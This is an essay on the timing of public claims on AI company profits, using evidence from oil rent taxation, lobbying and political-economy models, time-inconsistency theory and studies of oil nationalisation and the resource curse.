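# When to set up public claims on AI profits: evidence from oil, spectrum, railways and windfall taxes

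## Rents, windfalls and what it means to act early

Governments claim a public share of the profits of valuable industries by taxing profits, charging a fee on each unit sold, auctioning the right to operate or holding shares in the companies. Some save the proceeds in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that often draws on resource revenue. In 2025 and 2026 economists, lawyers and politicians, many of them American, proposed similar measures for artificial intelligence (AI). Many expect AI to bring very large profits to a few companies and fear that it will cut the earnings of many workers. Such measures are called benefit sharing, a general term for any arrangement that passes part of the gains from AI to people who do not own the companies.

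Some writers hold that governments must establish public claims on AI profits before the companies become rich and organised enough to block them. Others answer that a government that legislates before the profits exist will probably tax the wrong thing. Similar disputes arose over oil, radio spectrum and railways, so their histories can serve as evidence, provided that terms such as "windfall" and "early" mean the same thing in each case.

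### Rent and windfall

In economics, rent is income above what it takes to bring an investment, a worker or a resource into use. For example, an oil field might cost 20 dollars a barrel to develop and run, including the return its investors require. If oil sells at 25 dollars and the company expects that price to last, it drills and earns a rent of 5 dollars a barrel. If a war abroad then pushes the price to 80 dollars while the field's costs stay the same, the rent rises to 60 dollars. The extra 55 dollars are a windfall, which is a large rent that its recipient did not expect or did not earn by extra effort.

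Economists like taxes on rent because they don't change the decision to drill. A 50 per cent tax on the rent of this field collects 2.50 dollars a barrel at the low price and 30 dollars at the high one, and in both cases the company is better off drilling than not. A royalty is a charge on sales that ignores costs. When oil sells at 25 dollars, a 25 per cent royalty takes 6.25 dollars and leaves the company 18.75 dollars for oil that costs 20 to produce, so the field stays undeveloped. A neutral rent tax avoids this by sharing costs and revenues at the same rate, which means a project worth doing before tax is still worth doing after it. At 50 per cent, the state would pay 10 of the 20 dollars of cost and take half of the sales, leaving it with the same 2.50 or 30 dollars.

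Rent and windfall are harder to separate in practice than in the example. In *Taxing Windfall Profits in the Energy Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Baunsgaard and Vernon (2022) explain that the size of a windfall depends on the price the investor had assumed. If the oil company had expected 60 dollars, its windfall would be 20 dollars instead of 55, but the rent would still be 60. A tax office can check prices and costs, but not what a company's board expected years ago. Baunsgaard and Vernon therefore advise governments to tax the rent, which includes the windfall. When newspapers write about a windfall tax, they usually mean one that targets the sudden gain and that a legislature passes after the gain has appeared.

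Oil earns rent because good fields are scarce and no one can make more of them. Other rents are less secure. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, name unimproved land, spectrum rights, datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits as possible sources in an economy that runs on AI. Monopoly profits can shrink, and Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, observes that opening concentrated AI markets to competition may be fairer but leave less rent for a government to share out.

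### Incumbents and their means of resistance

An incumbent is a company of any size that already holds a valuable position and gains from keeping the rules as they are. A small firm that holds the oil licence for a stretch of sea is an incumbent there, while an oil giant still bidding for a licence is not. Suppliers, shareholders and towns that depend on the industry usually come to share the incumbent's interest, a process that Parson describes for technologies in general in *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

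Lobbying and election spending are two of the five main ways such a company can resist a public claim. Lobbying is the most common. The company holds the cost figures, and if it persuades the ministry that the field costs 35 dollars a barrel when it really costs 20, the ministry will fail to count a quarter of the rent at the high price. The company can also spend money to elect friendly candidates or defeat hostile ones, which can have an effect before anyone has drafted a bill.

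Threats to cut investment often change a tax without stopping it. Baunsgaard and Vernon note that governments introducing temporary windfall taxes come under pressure to add generous incentives to calm investors. Britain's 2022 levy on energy profits came with an 80 per cent investment allowance.

Lawsuits are the fourth route. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own shares. They expect opponents to call it a taking, meaning a seizure of property for which the state owes fair market value, and to argue that it is a "direct tax", which the US Constitution requires Congress to apportion among the states.

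The last route is to negotiate terms in advance. A company about to invest in a field can ask for a stabilisation clause, a contract term in which the state promises not to worsen the company's terms later. According to Baunsgaard and Vernon, such clauses can limit the effect of new laws on existing projects in many countries, though not in Norway, Britain or the United States. So an early agreement can protect the company just as well as the public. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see the same danger in AI. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill based on their idea, and soon afterwards President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary scheme instead. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz fear that non-voting stakes negotiated in private will take the place of a law.

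### Early and late

A measure is early if a government adopts it before it is clear how large the rent will be and who will receive it. After that it is late. In the oil example, even a tax passed in the field's first year is late if the price has already reached 80 dollars, while a tax passed thirty years after the country's first well can still be early for unexplored waters.

The size of the gains and who will receive them can also become clear at different times, as is happening with AI. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, writing in the summer of 2026, pointed to the trillion-dollar stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. Investors already had a firm opinion about who would receive the gains. But Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, note that the rise in AI share prices "does not reflect taxable profits—yet". This gap is common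 in technology. Amazon and Uber, for example, reported losses for years and made large profits only once they dominated their markets. Ordinary income tax collects little from such companies until they are incumbents, which is why *Sharing the Algorithm* treats it as a delayed tool.

### The four parts of a regime

Huang and Manning, in *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth*, hold up Norway as a country that dealt well with sudden riches. In their account the government asserted its rights over the North Sea's oil when the oil company Esso began to tap it in 1967. It now taxes oil at 78 per cent, and the money flows into a sovereign wealth fund. Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, give a date for the assertion of ownership and none for the tax rate or the fund. Yet these are separate decisions, and a country may take one of them decades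 before another. A regime for sharing rent has four parts:

1. Who owns the asset. The state may own the oil until it leaves the ground, or the landowner may, or whoever finds it.
2. Who may change the terms later. A reserved power, meaning a clause in a law or charter that lets the legislature alter the terms afterwards, keeps the question open. A stabilisation clause closes it.
3. The rate of the public share, including any trigger, which is a threshold such as a price or profit level at which a public share starts automatically.
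4. How the money is used: current spending, debt, savings or payments to citizens.

The four parts differ in how much a legislature has to know. It can declare that the state owns whatever lies under the seabed without knowing whether there is oil there. But to set a fixed royalty it has to guess at prices and costs, and the 25 per cent royalty in the example shows how badly that can go. Advice to "act early" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the four parts should come early.

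### What counts as success

A public claim on rent has to pass four tests. First, it has to be adopted in law or contract. A history that covers only enacted taxes leaves out every tax that incumbents blocked. Second, it has to raise roughly what its authors expected when they adopted it. An investment allowance like Britain's can leave a tax in force but remove much of its revenue.

The measure also has to survive opposition, including a change of government. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's main objection to a contractual stake in AI companies is that the current administration or the next could unwind it without asking the public.

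Finally, the money has to reach the public. Bunn and Muresiano give the example of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. It has long reached few of those eligible, partly because it is hard to prove that trade caused a particular layoff. Their example of success is Loudoun County, Virginia, where ordinary property tax on data centres helped the authorities lower residents' tax burden in 2025 without any special AI measure. A regime can do well on three of these tests and fail the fourth, so a single verdict of "worked" or "failed" leaves out a lot.

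### The claim and its rival

Huang and Manning give the strongest version of the case for acting early. They argue that once AI has made redistribution necessary, those who control the AI economy may be able to evade meaningful taxation, and citizens may be too weak to insist on it. They expect this problem to be worse with AI than with earlier industries because AI could concentrate wealth faster, and because owners who no longer need a large workforce have less reason to compromise with workers. Their historical support is thin, since they name the Medici, the robber barons and the drug companies as powers that rewrote the rules in their own favour but do not examine any of these cases in detail.

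Huang and Manning also argue that legislating soon is not enough, because an agreement can be made early and still take effect late. One example is the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause begins to operate only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. Huang and Manning therefore prefer to spread skills, computing power and shares in AI widely beforehand, so that nobody has to collect from very rich companies later.

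MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that rivals may agree to share the gains from AI while nobody knows who will win. Their example is a race between the United States and China to build AI far beyond human ability, in which either side might value a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. The two options are worth the same on average, so the argument depends on the first fifth being worth more than each later fifth. That seems reasonable for wealth and less certain for power. The bargain must also be binding, since, as MacAskill and Moorhouse concede, the winner will have no incentive to share once it has won. Uncertainty about the winner therefore helps a measure to pass but does little by itself to make it last. They recommend preparing anyway, because little would be lost if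 much of the preparation turned out to be unnecessary, and because new institutions can take years to negotiate.

Some people who want early action expect a late tax to pass despite incumbents' opposition, but to be badly designed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged billionaires in January 2026 to support higher taxes on AI wealth. He wrote that if they refused a good version, they would "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob" (quoted in Axios, *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, 2026).

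Others argue that a government gains by waiting until it can see what it is taxing. Bunn and Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, an American research group, call the forecasts behind the AI tax proposals speculation, and say that if large gains do arrive, existing taxes on profits, property and capital gains will catch part of them. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* likewise argues that too little is known about an economy run by machines to begin rewriting the tax code for it. A policy analyst quoted in CQ Roll Call's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (2026) would wait until AI companies "start turning strong profits". Waiting may also give a government more bargaining power, since a company that has already built wells or data centres cannot easily move them. Political economists call this shift in power the obsolescing bargain.

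The historian of science David Collingridge saw merit in both positions. Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes him as saying that nobody can foresee the need for change while change is easy, and that "when the need for change is apparent, change has become expensive". Parson tested this dilemma against forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found it real but far from insurmountable. Advocates of pollution control often lost the first one or two fights and won later, when the harm had grown too large to dispute. Cars did get cleaner, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. This is the best evidence for patience, but it has two limits. Parson studied harms, not profits, and he counts technologies with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities among the hardest to manage, a description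 that fits AI rather well.

Several economists take a middle position. Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Dynan, Elmendorf, and Sheiner on Ai and Fiscal Policy* (2026), think the effects of AI are so uncertain that the most valuable policies are those that work across different scenarios. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, accept that taxing a true windfall does not reduce the investment behind it. But they doubt that today's tax system could capture one, expect any real revenue to be years away, and would rather raise taxes on capital income in general.

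Korinek and Lockwood advise governments to avoid commitments that would prevent later changes to their tax rules. For now, they oppose taxes on computing power, which they liken to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. But they also recommend that public funds buy shares in AI companies, because the return on shares rises and falls with AI's success, so nobody has to forecast it.

A tax on rent has the same property. Baunsgaard and Vernon think an oil regime should include one from the start, because investors can then allow for it before they commit, and a public share that grows with profits reduces the pressure for improvised taxes after a price surge. In the oil example, the legislature that votes for a 50 per cent rent tax at 25 dollars a barrel needs to know what a barrel costs to produce, but not that the price will reach 80. An auditor can establish the production cost for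 a well. For a company that spends most of its income on building the next AI model, it is much less clear how much of the spending is a cost of the present business and what return its investors require.

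## What economic theory says about waiting

No single economic theory deals with when to tax a new industry, but several models of lobbying, voting and investment cover parts of the question. A simple example with invented figures helps to connect them.

A company has a project with a 10 per cent chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing. The legislature is considering a 50 per cent tax on the yield. The company can block the bill by spending 20 on lobbying, campaigns and lawyers. Repealing the tax once it is law costs 60, because the company must then build a majority for repeal, whereas before it only had to prevent a majority for the tax.

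If the legislature acts before anyone knows whether the project will succeed, the company has a 0.1 probability of owing 50 in tax, an expected cost of 5. Blocking the bill would cost 20, so the company lets it pass. If the legislature waits until the project has succeeded, the tax will cost the full 50, so the company blocks the bill. If the law is already in force when the project succeeds, repealing it would cost more than the tax, so the company pays the tax.

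Now suppose that success yields 200. The early bill still passes, because the expected tax is only 10. But after a success the tax is 100, so it is worth spending 60 to remove it. The early law therefore does not last when the windfall is largest.

| Yield if the project succeeds | Expected tax beforehand | Tax after success | New bill after success | Law passed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
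| 30 | 1.5 | 15 | Passes | Survives |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | Company blocks it | Survives |
| 200 | 10 | 100 | Company blocks it | Company has it repealed |

With these costs, acting early makes a difference only for yields between 40 and 120. Below 40 a late tax would pass anyway, and above 120 even an early one does not last. A lower rate lasts at higher yields, so an early tax of 25 per cent holds for any yield up to 240. At the original rate, once the chance of success rises above 40 per cent, the expected tax on a yield of 100 exceeds 20, and the company blocks the bill before the project has earned anything. If stock market investors already expect a company to win, it can be too late to pass the tax long before the profits arrive.

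### Agreement while nobody knows the winner

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people agree more easily on lasting rules than on particular outcomes, because nobody can tell how a lasting rule will affect them personally. They called this a veil of uncertainty. Suppose ten companies are equally likely to win a prize of 100, and only one can win. If they agree to share half the prize equally, each expects to pay 5 and receive 5, so the agreement benefits only companies that want to reduce their risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse's bargain between rival powers works the same way.

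A public claim is different because the money leaves the group. The ten companies together face a certain loss of 50, although none of them knows who will bear it. One company alone would not spend 20 to block the bill, because its expected tax is only 5. If all ten split the cost, each pays 2 and the bill fails. Uncertainty about the winner therefore makes an early law easier to pass only if the rivals do not cooperate, and a trade association may be enough to get them to cooperate.

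Uncertainty can also turn voters against a measure that most of them would later support. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, imagine an economy in which 60 per cent of people work in a sector that a reform will hurt and 40 per cent in one that it will help. The reform moves a third of the workers in the first sector into the second, so in the end 60 per cent of the population gain 0.2 each and 40 per cent lose 0.2 each. If everyone knew in advance whether they would gain or lose, the reform would win by 60 votes to 40. But the workers in the threatened sector do not know which of them will move. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of 0.067, so it is rational for all of them to vote against the reform even if they are not averse to risk.

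Fernandez and Rodrik also give an example of the reverse. Here 90 per cent of people start in the threatened sector, and 20 of these 90 will gain 0.3 each while the other 70 lose 0.067 each. Each of them can expect to gain 0.015 on average, so everyone votes for a reform that will make 70 per cent of the population worse off. Voters who regret a law can repeal it, but rejecting a reform gives nobody new information, so it stays rejected. This is why Fernandez and Rodrik speak of a bias towards the status quo. They point to Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the firmest defender of the new policy.

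This means that a good early claim on profits may never be adopted, and a popular one may lose its majority once people see how it affects them. Ciccone (2004), in a comment on the same model, argues that a reform is more likely to last once it has passed, because it gives people a reason to move into the activities it favours. Those who have moved will vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known the outcome at the start.

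How much the status quo bias matters depends on how the gains and losses are spread. In a trade reform, many people lose, but voters cannot tell beforehand whether they will be among them. If a tax on economic rent is paid out equally to all citizens, nearly everyone knows they will gain a little, while one company loses a lot. Voters then face little of the uncertainty that defeats the trade reform, unless opponents persuade them that the tax will eliminate jobs or shrink their pensions.

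### Lobbying and the size of the stake

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with a lot to lose often defeat large groups whose members each have little to gain. If a tax of 50 million dollars on one company would give each of 50 million citizens one dollar, no citizen has much reason to campaign for it, especially as he gets the dollar whether he campaigns or not. The company would lose the full 50 million, so it has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. This difference hardly matters while the expected tax is small, but it grows as large profits become more likely.

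*Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) formally models this kind of lobbying in trade policy. Industry groups offer politicians contributions in exchange for favourable policies, and politicians weigh the money against voters' welfare. Goldberg and Maggi (1997) estimated from American trade protection in 1983 that politicians gave welfare between 50 and 88 times as much weight as contributions. If that estimate is right, contributions influence trade policy much less than cynics suppose.

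But the result is less reassuring for a rent tax than for a tariff. A tariff makes the country poorer overall, so a politician who cares about total welfare has a reason to refuse it. A perfect tax on rent only moves money from a company's owners to other citizens. It leaves total welfare unchanged, so concern for total welfare gives the politician no reason to keep it. In the model, a company could therefore get such a tax dropped for a small contribution unless another organised group bid to keep it. Real politicians do care who gets the money, and dropping the tax makes the country poorer if the owners are foreign. Still, the cost of 20 in the example may overstate what an industry would pay if its opponents were not organised.

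*Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud, 2007) argues, by contrast, that growing industries lobby less than declining ones. This fits the history of trade protection in the United States and Europe, where the most protected sectors, including agriculture, textiles, steel and shipbuilding, have been shrinking for decades. In a growing industry, any favour that raises profits attracts new companies, which compete until profits fall back to the normal return on the cost of entry. The companies that paid for the lobbying therefore gain nothing. In a declining industry, a company is worth less than it would cost to set up a new one, so profits can rise some way before anyone enters, and the existing companies keep what their lobbying wins.

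On this account, governments have less to fear from a young industry than Olson's argument suggests. But the model depends on free entry, which limits how well it applies to a public claim on profits. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud acknowledge that all industries will lobby where entry is impossible, and a lasting rent is usually a sign that others cannot enter. Where entry is easy, competition removes most of the rent and leaves little to tax, so the model is reassuring mainly about the industries that matter least here. Entry has also become less responsive to how highly the stock market values an industry. In *The Failure of Free Entry*, Gutierrez and Philippon studied American industries over 40 years and found that until the late 1990s, more companies entered industries where existing companies had high valuations. That link has since fallen to zero, which they attribute to lobbying and regulation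 rather than technology.

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud model lobbying for favours, but their reasoning can also be applied to lobbying against a tax. A company that has sunk its money and then faces a new tax is like one in a declining industry. Its value has fallen below the cost of entry, so it can get rid of the tax without drawing in new competitors who would erode the gain. They give this as the reason interest groups fight harder to avoid losses than to win gains. Read this way, their model supports passing the tax before companies invest, when they can still allow for it or stay away. The evidence for the mechanism is modest. In work on American data that was still in progress in 2007, falling demand went with more lobbying only where companies had large sunk costs, and only in some versions of the test.

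### Who holds political power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* that some societies fail to adopt technologies that would make them richer because powerful groups fear losing their power, not their money. Many economists instead argue that companies with old technology block the new one to protect their profits. Acemoglu and Robinson object that few economic losers have managed to stop a major change, and that the Luddites, the weavers who resisted mechanisation, failed. They add that a group strong enough to block a technology should also be strong enough to let it in and tax it.

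In their model a monopolist controls the government, and a rival has a better technology. The monopolist can block the rival at a cost C. It will do so if

(q − s)T + P − sR > C

Here T is what the ruler can collect from ordinary citizens, P is the profit from the old technology and R is the tax revenue available from the rival's new one. The ruler's chance of staying in power is q if the monopolist blocks the technology and s if it does not. In another illustration, T is 100, P is 20, R is 30 and C is 10. If the ruler is certain to stay in power either way (q and s are both 1), the left side is −10, so the ruler admits the rival and taxes it. If admitting the rival cuts the chance of staying in power from 0.9 to 0.5, the left side is 45 and the ruler blocks the technology.

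Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, while the Russian empire had 501 and the Habsburg empire 1,357. Landowners stood to lose money from industry in all four. In Britain and Germany they were confident of keeping political control, in Britain partly through the House of Lords, and did not resist. In Russia and Austria-Hungary the rulers feared that railways would bring revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reasons for the difference speculative, and a comparison of four countries is weak evidence.

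In the model, waiting to tax a new industry looks safe as long as the industry's owners are not in power, because secure rulers want the industry to grow so that they can tax it. The danger is that the owners may gain political control in the meantime. By the same reasoning, they would then give up money more readily than power, so they would probably resist public voting shares more than a tax of equal value.

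### Laws that create their own defenders

The political scientist Paul Pierson has collected reasons why laws become harder to remove after they pass, which help explain the repeal cost of 60 in the example. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) argues that programmes create "spoils", which give recipients a motive to organise. He cites Theda Skocpol's history of American Civil War pensions, in which veterans organised after the first generous laws and demanded more. A law can also give its supporters the means to organise. Where governments let trade unions run unemployment insurance, as in Sweden, workers had a reason to join a union, and membership rose quickly and stayed higher than elsewhere.

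The same process can work against a programme. American environmental and safety laws of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, and executives who had identified mainly with their own industry found they had a common interest. They formed or revived bodies such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. A public claim on one industry's rent may not unite businesses in this way, but a tax on all companies that use a technology could. Pierson admits that his cases are illustrations and that nobody knows how common such effects are.

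Political arrangements in general also become harder to change over time. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, draws on economists' explanation of why an early technology can keep its lead over a better one. It was expensive to set up, people have learned to use it, others have built things that fit it, and everyone expects it to stay. The same is true of tax offices, funds and laws. Markets sometimes correct a bad early choice because an investor can profit from a better one. Politics lacks this mechanism, politicians look only a few years ahead, and most political institutions are designed to be hard to change. Some courses of action therefore become "almost impossible to reverse".

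This is an argument for early action only if the early arrangement is a good one, because the same forces also strengthen a stabilisation clause that protects a company. The argument also depends on money reaching people, since a tax that collects nothing until a windfall arrives has no beneficiaries when the company decides whether to attack it. In the example, defenders who raised the cost of repeal from 60 to 110 would save the tax on a yield of 200, but they would have to be in place before the tax raised any money. The government would first have to pay them from another source, which makes early action more expensive than passing a law.

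### A tax that does not need a forecast

The example so far leaves out the project's cost. Suppose the company must spend 6 before it learns whether the project succeeds. The expected yield is 10 (a 10 per cent chance of 100), so without a tax the company expects to gain 4 and invests. Whether it would still invest under a 50 per cent tax depends on how the law treats the 6.

| Treatment of the cost | Company's expected income after tax | Cost to the company | Expected gain | Does it invest? |
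|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 50% levy on revenue | 5 | 6 | −1 | No |
| 50% tax, cost deductible only after success | 5.3 | 6 | −0.7 | No |
| 50% tax, state refunds half the cost at once | 5 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

The last row is a neutral rent tax, which halves the company's expected gain but never turns it into a loss. Collingridge described a dilemma in which a government knows too little if it acts early and can do too little if it acts late. The tax reduces the first problem. A legislature that imposes a 50 per cent levy on revenue has to guess whether the project will cost more than 5. With the refund, it doesn't have to guess, because the company goes ahead whenever the cost is below 10, as it would without the tax. The tax office must still be able to check the spending. The refund does not address the second problem, because a company with a large enough windfall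 can still get the law repealed.

In 1948 E. C. Brown suggested a proportional tax on a company's cash flow, with the state paying out in years when the cash flow was negative (Lund 2014, *State participation and taxation in Norwegian petroleum*). In 1975 Garnaut and Clunies Ross proposed a version for mines and oil fields in which the company carried its early losses forward with interest and deducted them from later income. Several economists objected that a company whose project fails has no later income to deduct from. This is the difference between the third and fourth rows of the table. Delayed deductions can be as good as an immediate refund only if the state adds interest and guarantees payment even when the company closes down.

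The missing refund also favours incumbents, because a company with other profitable fields can deduct a failed project's losses from their income and a newcomer cannot. Lund reports that this advantage was a main reason for Norway's reforms after 2000, which included direct refunds of exploration losses.

A neutral tax, however, requires the state to spend money it may not recover. If the state refunds half the cost of ten such projects, it pays 30 and expects to receive 50, but there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten will fail and it will receive nothing. Lund therefore warns that poorer countries may be unable to copy the Norwegian system, and suggests they could reduce the risk by licensing fields slowly. If a state shifts the risk to the companies instead, it has to accept some loss of investment.

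Cost-sharing also tempts companies to overstate their costs. In the example, a company that spends 6 and reports 12 gets back its whole outlay. Osmundsen (2008), in *Time Consistency in Petroleum Taxation*, observes that this often involves no fraud, because oil companies work with estimates and can choose the data and methods that suit them best. If the state had the companies' information, it could take 100 per cent of the rent without distorting any decision. Because it doesn't, the best available system can include a royalty, even though a royalty discourages some investment by ignoring costs. A company that reports low costs today can also expect a higher tax later, which gives it another reason to hide them. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

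### Sunk investment and surprise taxes

The economist Raymond Vernon (not the Vernon of the IMF note on windfalls) named the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). It depends on the company being unable to move its wells and pipelines once it has built them. In the example, after the project succeeds, the government could raise its share from 50 to 80 and the company would still rather keep 20 than abandon the field. A government that can raise its share this way loses nothing by waiting and ends up with more.

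This conflicts with the lobbying models, in which the company is strongest after the money has arrived, because the two assume different kinds of company. Vernon's company has assets it cannot move and is usually foreign to the country that taxes it. Osmundsen notes that Norwegian voters dislike large oil profits, perhaps most of all when the owners are foreign. A domestic company whose shareholders, workers and suppliers all vote is much harder to tax heavily, even if its assets are just as fixed.

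Bargaining power can also move away from governments. Osmundsen and Løvås, in *Trends and trade-offs in petroleum tax design*, describe three phases that roughly followed the oil price. From 1974 to 1984 prices were high, and governments raised taxes and nationalised fields. From 1984 to 2003 prices were low, and many governments cut taxes and offered companies new areas. From 2003 to 2008 prices rose and taxes went up again. High prices bring governments revenue and make companies compete for the remaining fields, while low prices leave governments short of money and dependent on companies that are cutting their budgets. A government that waits for a stronger bargaining position may find that the price has fallen in the meantime.

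The deeper objection to surprise taxes is that investors learn to expect them. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described how the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. The government in the example does best to promise a 50 per cent tax with refunds, and after the project succeeds it does best to take 80. A company that foresees this expects an income of 2 (a 10 per cent chance of keeping 20) against a cost of 3 after the refund, so it doesn't invest and the government collects nothing.

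The project fails because the state shares costs at one rate and takes revenue at another, not simply because the rate is high. If the government had announced 80 per cent from the start and also refunded 80 per cent of the cost, the company would expect 2 against a cost of 1.2 and would invest. Osmundsen makes the same point about taxes that rise with the oil price but do not fall with it. He adds that companies which distrust a government may also spend too little on the fields they do develop, or pump the oil out too fast and leave more of it in the ground.

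Courts and constitutions help only a little to keep a government to its word, because one parliament cannot normally bind the next. Osmundsen finds limited use in a proposal to write Norway's oil tax into its constitution, since parliament could amend the constitution within four years, a short time in the life of an oil field. The remaining restraint is reputation, because a government that breaks its word may lose future projects. In the example, the surprise brings the government an extra 30 once. Each new project that companies would otherwise have started is worth 2 to the government on average (5 in tax minus 3 in refunds), so the loss of 15 projects cancels the gain. A government that expects ten new projects a year would regret the surprise before the end of the second year, but one with a single large field and nothing left to license would have no future projects to lose.

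Osmundsen's models lead to the same result. If everyone knows when the last round will be, the government has no reason to hold back in that round. Companies foresee this, so trust fails from the first round. Trust can last if the end is uncertain and companies punish a surprise with several years of low investment. Even a ruthless government may then behave reasonably for a long time to protect its reputation. But oil fields usually outlast governments, and a minister who will leave office in two years may not care about investment ten years from now.

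One solution is to write the higher share into the original terms. Osmundsen sees no conflict between credibility and rates that rise with profit, as long as the first contract includes them. He and Løvås analyse a model of Angola's deep-water contracts, in which the companies pay the initial costs, recover them from up to half of the oil produced and divide the remaining oil with the state. A company receives 80 per cent of this remainder while its return on investment is below 10 per cent, and its share falls in steps to 15 per cent once the return passes 50 per cent. The state's share therefore rises in a boom without a new law. According to Osmundsen and Løvås, Angola and Norway were among the very few countries whose fiscal systems stayed stable as oil prices rose.

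A trigger of this kind removes the surprise but not the cost to the investor. An 80 per cent rate that starts automatically after a success would stop the project in the example, just as a surprise claim does when investors expect it, unless the state also bore more of the 6. The Angolan terms instead compensate the companies by letting them recover 140 per cent of their capital spending.

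## What statistical studies and a field experiment show about oil and gas discoveries

The models of lobbying and of the obsolescing bargain disagree about whether the company or the state is stronger once the profits arrive. Researchers have the most data on this question for oil, because dozens of countries have found it at different dates and under very different governments, and the industry records the discovery date and size of each large field.

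### When governments seize oil companies

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalisation, the most drastic way for a state to change the terms after a company has invested. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, they counted 73 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002. The published article extends the period to 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when political institutions that limit a ruler's power, such as courts, elections and a parliament that controls the budget, were weak. The result also held within countries, so a country was more likely to nationalise in periods when its institutions had weakened.

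It is not obvious why a government would take over the wells when a tax that rises with the oil price would collect the windfall and leave a more efficient company in charge. Guriev and his co-authors argue that the concern for reputation Osmundsen describes can fail to restrain a government when the price spikes, because the oil it could take now may then be worth more to it than future investment. Triggers like those in Angola's contracts therefore depend on the government's concern for its reputation, as any other promise does.

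This supports the view that states grow stronger after companies have sunk their money. But most of the seizures happened in the 1970s, so much of the evidence comes from one wave, in which governments may have copied each other. The data also leave out ordinary tax increases, so they don't show how often well-governed countries raised their share late without seizing anything. All the companies were foreign, as in Vernon's theory, so the results are weak evidence about domestic ones.

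### Good government and the resource curse

Countries rich in oil or minerals have often grown more slowly than others, a pattern economists call the resource curse. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik showed that the pattern depends on the quality of institutions. They compared the growth of 87 countries between 1965 and 1990 and let the effect of resource exports vary with an index of institutional quality that runs from 0 to 1. Where the index was low, larger resource exports went with slower growth. The harm shrank as the index rose and disappeared at about 0.93, a level that only 15 of the 87 countries reached.

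The index averages ratings of the rule of law, the civil service, corruption, and the risk that a government will expropriate companies or break contracts. The ratings date from the early 1980s, well into the period, so slow growth may have lowered them, as well as weak institutions slowing growth. A country's score also falls if it changes the terms of a signed contract, which is one way to make a late public claim. Even so, *Evidence for a Presource Curse?* (Cust and Mihalyi, 2017) describes the importance of institutions as an emerging consensus.

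Some of the countries that handled oil well also legislated early, but the early laws may not be why they did well. Countries do not get good institutions at random, and a capable government may both legislate early and spend wisely. Researchers call this an identification problem because several explanations fit the data and researchers cannot tell from the data which one is right.

The raw figures can be misleading. Suppose that 50 countries have good governments and 50 have bad ones, and that good governments succeed with their oil 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 20 per cent, whatever the date of their laws. If good governments also tend to legislate early, countries with early laws will succeed more often even though the timing of the laws makes no difference.

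| | Legislate early | Legislate late |
|---|---|---|
| Good government | 40 countries, 32 succeed | 10 countries, 8 succeed |
| Bad government | 10 countries, 2 succeed | 40 countries, 8 succeed |
| All | 34 of 50 succeed | 16 of 50 succeed |

In the bottom row, acting early appears to double a country's chances, although timing makes no difference. A researcher who knew which governments were good could see this by comparing within each row. Real researchers have only rough ratings of government quality, so any differences in quality that the ratings miss will look like an effect of timing.

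### Discoveries and later democracy

Researchers can get around this problem by studying events that governments do not control. A government can decide when to open its territory to drilling, so the date of its first oil find partly reflects policy, but it has much less influence over when the biggest finds come. In *More Oil, Less Democracy*, Tsui (2011) used records of oil discoveries around the world to identify the few years in which each country's major discoveries were concentrated, then compared democracy scores before and after that peak.

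Discovering 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, put a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades. In a summary of the work, Tsui puts the difference between Jordan and Saudi Arabia at about 30 points. The effect was larger where the oil was high-quality and cheap to extract, because the rent is largest there. Discoveries had essentially no effect in countries that were already democracies, such as Norway, which had been one for more than 70 years when it found oil.

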